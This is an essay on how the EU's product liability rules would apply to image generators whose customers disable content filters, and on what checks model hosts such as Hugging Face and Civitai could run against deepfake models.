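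People harmed by software often struggle to prove what went wrong. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a victim who still has excessive difficulty proving the claim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

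Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so until a late country acts, its courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product.

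### When a customer of release B turns off a filter

Suppose the company launches release B in January 2027 and lets customers turn off every filter. The maker of a photo app switches off the sexual content filter. A user of the app then makes a fake nude of a colleague and sends it around the office, and a doctor diagnoses the colleague with depression.

The colleague could sue the app maker as the app's manufacturer. The depression counts as damage if it is medically recognised. The app appears to break the AI Act's ban on systems without adequate safeguards against such images. If the court regards the ban as a mandatory safety rule, it must presume that the app was defective.

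The company that supplied the generator could be liable too, because the manufacturer of a defective component shares responsibility for the finished product. It would argue that the generator was safe when supplied and that the app maker chose to remove the protection. The colleague could reply that the company designed the switch, expected customers to use it and could have kept this filter on. I don't expect "substantial modification" to help the company much, since its own menu offered the change. The company also still runs the generator, so it cannot easily claim that the defect arose after the product left its control.

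The company could try to recover the money from the app maker under their contract, but the contract cannot remove the colleague's claim. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability also stays the same even if someone else, such as the malicious user, contributed to the harm. The company could still dispute that a defect in its generator caused the depression.

Records of the filter settings would help the company if they show that it kept a filter on and the app maker evaded it. If no records exist, there is nothing to disclose, but the gap may help the colleague argue that proof is excessively difficult. A company that deletes its logs early may therefore lose its best defence.

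The result would be different for release C. If the app maker downloaded the generator, deleted its filter and sold the app, it would still be liable as the app's manufacturer. The original developer would have a better defence, especially if it had removed sexual images from the training data. If the user had made the picture at home with a downloaded copy, the colleague would probably have to rely on national law against the user.

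### How much to ask of hosts

The case for placing duties on hosts is that they can act after the developer has lost control, and that there are few of them compared with users. Wang and colleagues found that the archive site stored 3,820 of its harmful model files on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the folders involved had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face could require a description for image models and examine accounts that upload hundreds of unlabelled files.

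The work required depends on the kind of check. Gomes puts the number of public models on Hugging Face at more than two million in 2025. At five minutes each, employees would need about 167,000 hours to check them all, or around 100 people working for a year. Comparing each file's hash with a list of known deepfake models would take very little work. It would miss a file that someone had altered even slightly, but the archive's own users look up models by hash, so many copies must be exact. Sites could share such a list so that small ones would not need to build their own.

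Automated checks on new files are more likely to remove lawful ones. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of deepfake models and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Its results would differ greatly between the two sites if it were applied to the models that Hawkins and colleagues sorted by hand.

| | Flux models on Civitai | Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake models | 1,085 | 11 |
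| Other models | 1,987 | 3,861 |
| Deepfake models caught | About 1,031 | About 10 |
| Other models wrongly flagged | About 40 | About 77 |

Nearly all the flags would be correct on Civitai, but almost nine out of ten would be wrong on Hugging Face, so a person should review a flagged model before Hugging Face removes it. Political speech needs particular care. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Giving reasons for each removal and allowing appeals would make such mistakes easier to correct, though it would not prevent them.

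Foreign sites are harder to regulate. The Digital Services Act applies to any site that offers its service in the EU, but an anonymous operator abroad may ignore it. Other operators may leave a market instead of changing their rules. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, cite a record of Civitai blocking British visitors in July 2025. Payment companies can have more influence than a distant regulator, as they did over Civitai's ban. But they answer to no court for their choice of content rules, and they have little influence over a free archive.

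Gomes warns that restrictions can push people from supervised services to unsupervised ones. This is a good reason not to ban hosted open models, but a weaker objection to filters against child abuse material, because a host that knowingly lets people make it to keep them under supervision is helping them commit the crime. The risk is greater for borderline material, where a service that blocks too much may drive away artists and researchers who would otherwise accept some monitoring.

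None of these duties covers local use, which is becoming easier. Hawkins and colleagues studied LoRA add-ons, each of which imitates one person and takes about 20 photographs to make. Cui and colleagues found that newer tools can work from a single photograph without a personal add-on, and that 56% of the fake sexual images and videos in their study showed people who were not celebrities. Removing a celebrity's LoRA from a download site does not help these victims. To protect them, sites would have to act against general undressing tools, and hosted services would have to block requests for such content.
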